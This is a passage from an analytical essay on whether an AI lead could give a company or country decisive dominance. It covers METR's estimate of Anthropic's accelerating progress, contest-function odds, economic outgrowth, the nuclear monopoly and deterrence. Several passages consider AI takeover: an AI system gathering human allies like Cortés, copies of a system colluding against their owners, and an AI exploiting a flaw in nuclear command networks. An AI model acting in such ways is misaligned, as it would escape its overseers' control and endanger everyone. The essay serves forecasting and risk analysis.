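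Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the difference besides Anthropic pulling away. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

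Outsiders can't check the whole case because, METR reports, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Public scores may also miss an acceleration. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' statistical method reliably detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but it needs the newest models' scores. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by the old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are added.

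Faster progress can make the same delay matter more, even if rivals speed up too and the lead stays the same length. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by four months, or eight index points. At that rate of two points a month, a seven-month delay means a gap of 14 points. If progress were half as fast, the gap would be seven points.

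### Why an index cannot give the odds of winning

Converting a lead in index points into a chance of winning requires a contest function. In the difference form, which depends only on the gap between the two sides' scores, a ten-point lead gives the leader a 62% chance of winning if the slope is 0.05 per point and over 99% if it is 0.5. The next table applies the same two slopes to leads of four, seven and nine months, counting each month as two points.

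| Lead | Index points | Chance if the slope is 0.05 | Chance if the slope is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 | 60% | 98% |
| 7 months | 14 | 67% | 99.9% |
| 9 months | 18 | 71% | 99.99% |

Analysts work hard to determine whether the American lead is four months or nine, a difference that changes the forecast probability by 11 percentage points with the shallow slope. The choice of slope changes it by far more, but no benchmark measures the slope needed here, because the slopes that Epoch fits describe scores on fixed questions. CAISI's scale has the same limitation. As in chess, 400 points represent a tenfold increase in the odds, but on CAISI's scale these are the odds of solving a task rather than of beating a rival.

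A few real contests could rule out extreme values for the slope. A side with a 62% chance of winning each contest wins ten in a row less than 1% of the time, while a side with a 99.3% chance does so about 93% of the time. We could therefore learn a lot about the slope for winning contracts from ten bids for similar contracts between firms whose models were ten points apart, but little about the slope for a blockade.

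Revenue is the best current evidence that AI capability produces other advantages. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue grew three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, although their best models have rarely been far apart in capability. Other factors, such as the choice of customers, must explain much of the difference.

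### Outgrowing the rest of the world

An actor could also become dominant by getting richer than everyone else, without attacking anyone. Take a bloc with 25% of world output, about the share of the United States. If AI lets it grow 30% a year while everyone else grows 3%, then after ten years its output relative to theirs is

$$\frac{25}{75} \times \left(\frac{1.30}{1.03}\right)^{10} \approx 3.42$$

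That gives the bloc about 77% of world output. In the ratio form of the contest function, the bloc's chance of prevailing against everyone else combined is 77% if the exponent $m$ is 1, and 92% if $m$ is 2.

If "decisive" means a 99% chance of winning, the date depends heavily on the exponent $m$. The bloc needs about 24 years when $m$ is 1, 15 years when it is 2 and 9 years when it is 5. The growth rates matter just as much. If other countries adopted the same technology and grew 20% a year, the bloc would have only 43% of world output after ten years.

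Forethought, a research organisation, argues that growth itself could widen the gap. Today's large economies don't grow faster just because they are large. If AI and robots could do all the work, however, an economy could invest its output in more workers, who would produce more output to invest. The growth rate would then rise with the size of the economy. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

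$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0 t}$$

where $Y_0$ is an economy's starting output and $k$ sets how strongly size speeds up growth. With $k$ at 0.001, two economies of 60 and 40 that never trade would start by growing 6% and 4% a year.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

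The formula gives infinite output two months later, so it must fail before then. Forethought also notes that most economists don't expect the future it describes. But it shows how a moderate lead could become an overwhelming one without any difference in skill.

Trade changes who has the lead, because if the other 75% of the world economy trades freely within itself, it is the larger economy and outgrows the bloc. A country therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with its allies, for this argument to work in its favour. The United States and its allies already have that. To show how the United States could get there alone, Forethought points to the industrial revolution, when Britain's share of world output rose eightfold. An eightfold rise relative to everyone else would take the United States from 25% to about 73%.

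No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Forethought imagines a break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that had produced more than half of world output would still do so, and if its economy then doubled every year or faster, it would soon recover. Threatening to cut off trade might also be enough to win better terms of trade.

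Forethought finds copying a more serious objection. Followers can buy, take apart or steal technologies that the leader had to discover. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping the foreign firms that run those factories and employ those workers. German factories, for example, might build the new robots. To stop this, a government would have to block sales that make its own companies richer. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading.

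A lead that would otherwise fade might become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space, which are vast compared with those on Earth. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of the resources in space, and other countries would have strong reasons to prevent it.

It would be harder for a company to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought imagines a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and robots, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. To overtake the rest in nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month, since nine doublings multiply it by 512. Forethought originally expected capital to double about once a year after AI matched human abilities. At that rate,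 the company would need almost nine years, even if nobody else's capital grew. Forethought later judged faster doubling more plausible, because AI might improve much further before the company started expanding. The company would also need its government not to interfere during the expansion.

### GDP and the conquistadors

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, argued that forecasters should focus on when people lose the ability to change the outcome rather than on economic output, because that loss could happen before economic growth speeds up. A company might use its best systems for research before selling them, and an AI system that broke into a military network would add nothing to GDP.

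In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, from the same year, Kokotajlo uses three conquests to show that small groups can defeat far larger ones. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal with at most a few thousand. Their weapons and ships were better, but Kokotajlo also stresses their experience and their skill at exploiting local conflicts.

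A count of their starting resources would not have predicted this. If the Aztec Empire had 5 million people, Cortés was outnumbered 10,000 to one, and the ratio form with $m = 1$ gives him a one in 10,000 chance of winning. But by the final siege he had tens of thousands of local allies, and only about one in a hundred of the attackers were Spaniards. Most of the power that won the war had belonged to other people at the start. An AI system without resources of its own would also need allies, and it could communicate with far more people at once than Cortés could.

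Critics of the comparison point out that smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec capital's population before the siege. Afonso's conquests are the best counterexample, since the peoples of the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. But Afonso took ports rather than empires, and the last Inca state held out until 1572.

The three cases are also successes chosen after the fact. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida, and only four of the expedition's members reached Mexico, eight years later. To estimate how often small, well-armed groups prevail, a forecaster would have to count the failures too. Three successes are enough to show that a tiny group can take over, which matters if a forecast gives that no chance.

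### What could stop a leader

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from its first test in July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, and it had by far the world's largest economy. During those years, communists took power in Czechoslovakia, the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin for almost a year, and the communists in China came close to winning the civil war. The United States responded to the blockade by flying in food and coal.

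Part of the reason is that the United States took years to build an arsenal. It had two weapons at the end of 1945, 13 at the end of 1947 and about 170 in 1949. In May 1949, a committee of American officers studied a planned nuclear attack on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. American intelligence also overestimated how long the lead would last, taking mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Spies had helped the Soviet project.

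Another interpretation is that the United States could have used its nuclear monopoly to dominate but chose not to. Bostrom considers whether it could have built weapons faster and threatened to destroy any rival programme, and suggests that an AI system might have fewer inhibitions than a human government. The monopoly therefore shows that a great lead in one domain need not result in domination, but it doesn't prove that domination was impossible.

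Today a leader would face nuclear-armed rivals. If an attack had a 99% chance of destroying each of a rival's 300 warheads, independently of the others, there would be a 95% chance that at least one survived. Even at 99.9% per warhead, that chance would be 26%. An AI system might avoid this problem by finding a single flaw in the network that controls all the warheads, but the attacker would have to be nearly certain that exploiting the flaw would work, without being able to test it.

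Rivals might also act before the leader was ready. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage any AI project that threatened to dominate them, by hacking it or, if necessary, bombing its data centres. They expect this threat to deter states from seeking dominance. Deterrence works best when rivals can see what a project is doing. Satellites can photograph cooling towers, although Cottier and Bye's highest estimate for Horinger is still four times their lowest. Better training methods don't show up in satellite images, and METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how fast its models were improving.

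The last obstacle is that everyone else could unite against the growing bloc, which the 77% forecast already assumes. Against only one country that began with 17% of world output, about China's share, and grew 3% a year, the bloc's chance after ten years would be 94% with an exponent of 1. Keeping its opponents divided would help the bloc about as much as raising the exponent from 1 to 2.

Barak and Edelman argued that human leaders would have AI as well, and the same applies to coalitions. Any country can download models that are a few months behind the best. Having AI helps defenders less against an AI system acting for itself if they rely on copies of that system, because the copies might cooperate with one another instead of with their owners.

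### What to forecast instead of one number

Forecasters could replace a single rating with separate measures for each domain. For the United States and China, these would currently show an American lead of several months in models, a far larger American lead in chips, and a Chinese lead in electricity. The separate measures matter because a shortage in one domain can limit what a country gains from the others, as when a country builds more power stations but has no chips to use the electricity. Averaging the measures would hide these limits.

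Forecasters could also estimate how long each conversion takes and compare it with how long the lead is likely to last. Cottier and Bye assume that Huawei's chips take four months to go from sale to use in a data centre, so a seven-month lead could affect where the next chips go, but it is too short to build a navy. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and turning it into a large arsenal took most of that time. AI might shorten some of these delays, and forecasters who expect this should say which ones.

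Thresholds stated in advance make it harder to reinterpret the evidence later. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate of the speedup at Anthropic was well above that, and the error is visible only because Greenblatt had given numbers.

Even when a threshold is written down, people can disagree about whether it has been crossed. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic discussed the danger from AI systems that automate research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from METR's assessment and Anthropic's safety policy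 that the company appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A useful threshold would therefore specify the measure, the models it covers and who judges the result.

Thresholds for conversion and sufficiency are rarer. A forecaster could estimate the probability that, by the end of 2028, one developer earns more than all its competitors combined, a country with the best models wins most bids against rivals a year behind, or a navy can continuously track every missile submarine of another nuclear power. Most of these events would leave the country or company far short of world domination, but forecasters could score their predictions and learn which step of the argument they had misjudged.
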